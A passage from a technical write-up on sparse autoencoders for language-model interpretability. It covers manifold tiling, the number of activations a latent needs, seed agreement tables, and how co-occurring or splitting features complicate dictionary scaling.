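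Later work makes this check less reassuring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens of activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread manifolds such as years, colours and temperatures over many partly redundant latents, well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. Comparing decoder directions failed to reveal which latents belonged to the same manifold, while comparing which latents were active together worked much better. Gemma Scope could therefore contain a good deal of coarse tiling that the neighbour test misses. The test is still some evidence against extreme tiling, because thousands of latents packed onto one circle would have to be close together. Bhalla and colleagues used only two widths, 8 and 16 times the length of the activation vector, so their results don't show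 whether the number of latents per manifold keeps growing with width.

### How many activations a latent needs

The derivation assumes a fixed requirement $M$. The closest thing to a measurement of $M$ comes from comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. They matched the latents of independent runs one to one and grouped the pairs by how often they activate. Multiplying those rates by the 500 million training tokens gives approximate activation counts.

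| Activations during training | Latents | Mean cosine similarity between matched latents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 1,200 to 27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 27,000 to 600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 600,000 to 13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 13 million to 300 million | 33 | 0.96 |

The similarity rises gradually with no obvious threshold, so $M$ depends on how precise a direction the researcher wants. A thousand activations seem too few. If the same relation held in a 16.8-million-latent dictionary trained under the $n^{0.65}$ rule, its rarest latents, with about 900 activations each, would fall in the first row, with a similarity of about 0.5.

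These figures can't isolate the effect of more examples, because a frequent latent also accounts for more of the loss, and frequent features may be easier to identify for other reasons. Agreement between seeds kept rising during training, and for BatchTopK it was still rising after 250,000 steps, but that curve covers whole dictionaries, not latents of a given frequency.

The requirement also depends on the SAE's design. A toy test used 16 known features, with three active on each of 50,000 examples, so every feature occurred about 9,400 times. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

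Ghosh and colleagues found that latents can be matched to counterparts in a reference SAE well before their directions are accurate. In their BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder of 67% of latents matched the same latent in the 500-million-token reference, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. By 50 million tokens the share had risen to 83%, but only 29% of latents passed the stricter test of close agreement in both directions. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 80 active per token would by then average about 240,000 activations per latent. For real language models, $M$ may therefore be in the hundreds of thousands if the goal is a reproducible direction.

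### Features that overlap, split or differ in strength

Real features don't occur independently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Features that usually occur together are also hard to separate, though less so. If a rare feature appears without its common partner only 5% of the time, the two can be clearly distinguished only in those occurrences, and the SAE might need up to 20 times as many tokens as the rare feature's frequency alone suggests.

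Song and colleagues found that an SAE trained on grouped synthetic features favoured the frequent ones but did not learn them in strict order of frequency. They built 800 features in 10 groups of 80, made some groups more common than others, and drew all the features in each example from a single group. The strict model would give all 80 of the SAE's latents to the most common group. By their fitted formula, that group got about 38, and the rest went to rarer groups.

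The assumption that each feature gets one latent is also a simplification. If it held, a narrow dictionary's latents would reappear in every wider one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested this on Gemini SAEs and found matches in all the larger dictionaries for 59% of latents at a width of 512, 73% at 4,096 and 49% at 32,768. Agreement between two seeds at the same width fell from 92% at 512 latents to 54% at 32,768. Undertrained rare latents would produce that decline, but so would an SAE that can split the same features in several equally good ways.

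The model's results also depend on giving every feature equal weight. The squared error that a latent removes grows with the square of its feature's strength, so a feature three times as strong justifies a latent at a ninth of the frequency. If rare features tend to be stronger, a dictionary of a given width will include rarer features than the model predicts, and their latents will need correspondingly more tokens. Researchers also value features differently. Someone studying common grammatical features could ignore the last column of the activation table above and use the compute for width, while someone looking for a very rare behaviour needs a long run, however wide the dictionary is.
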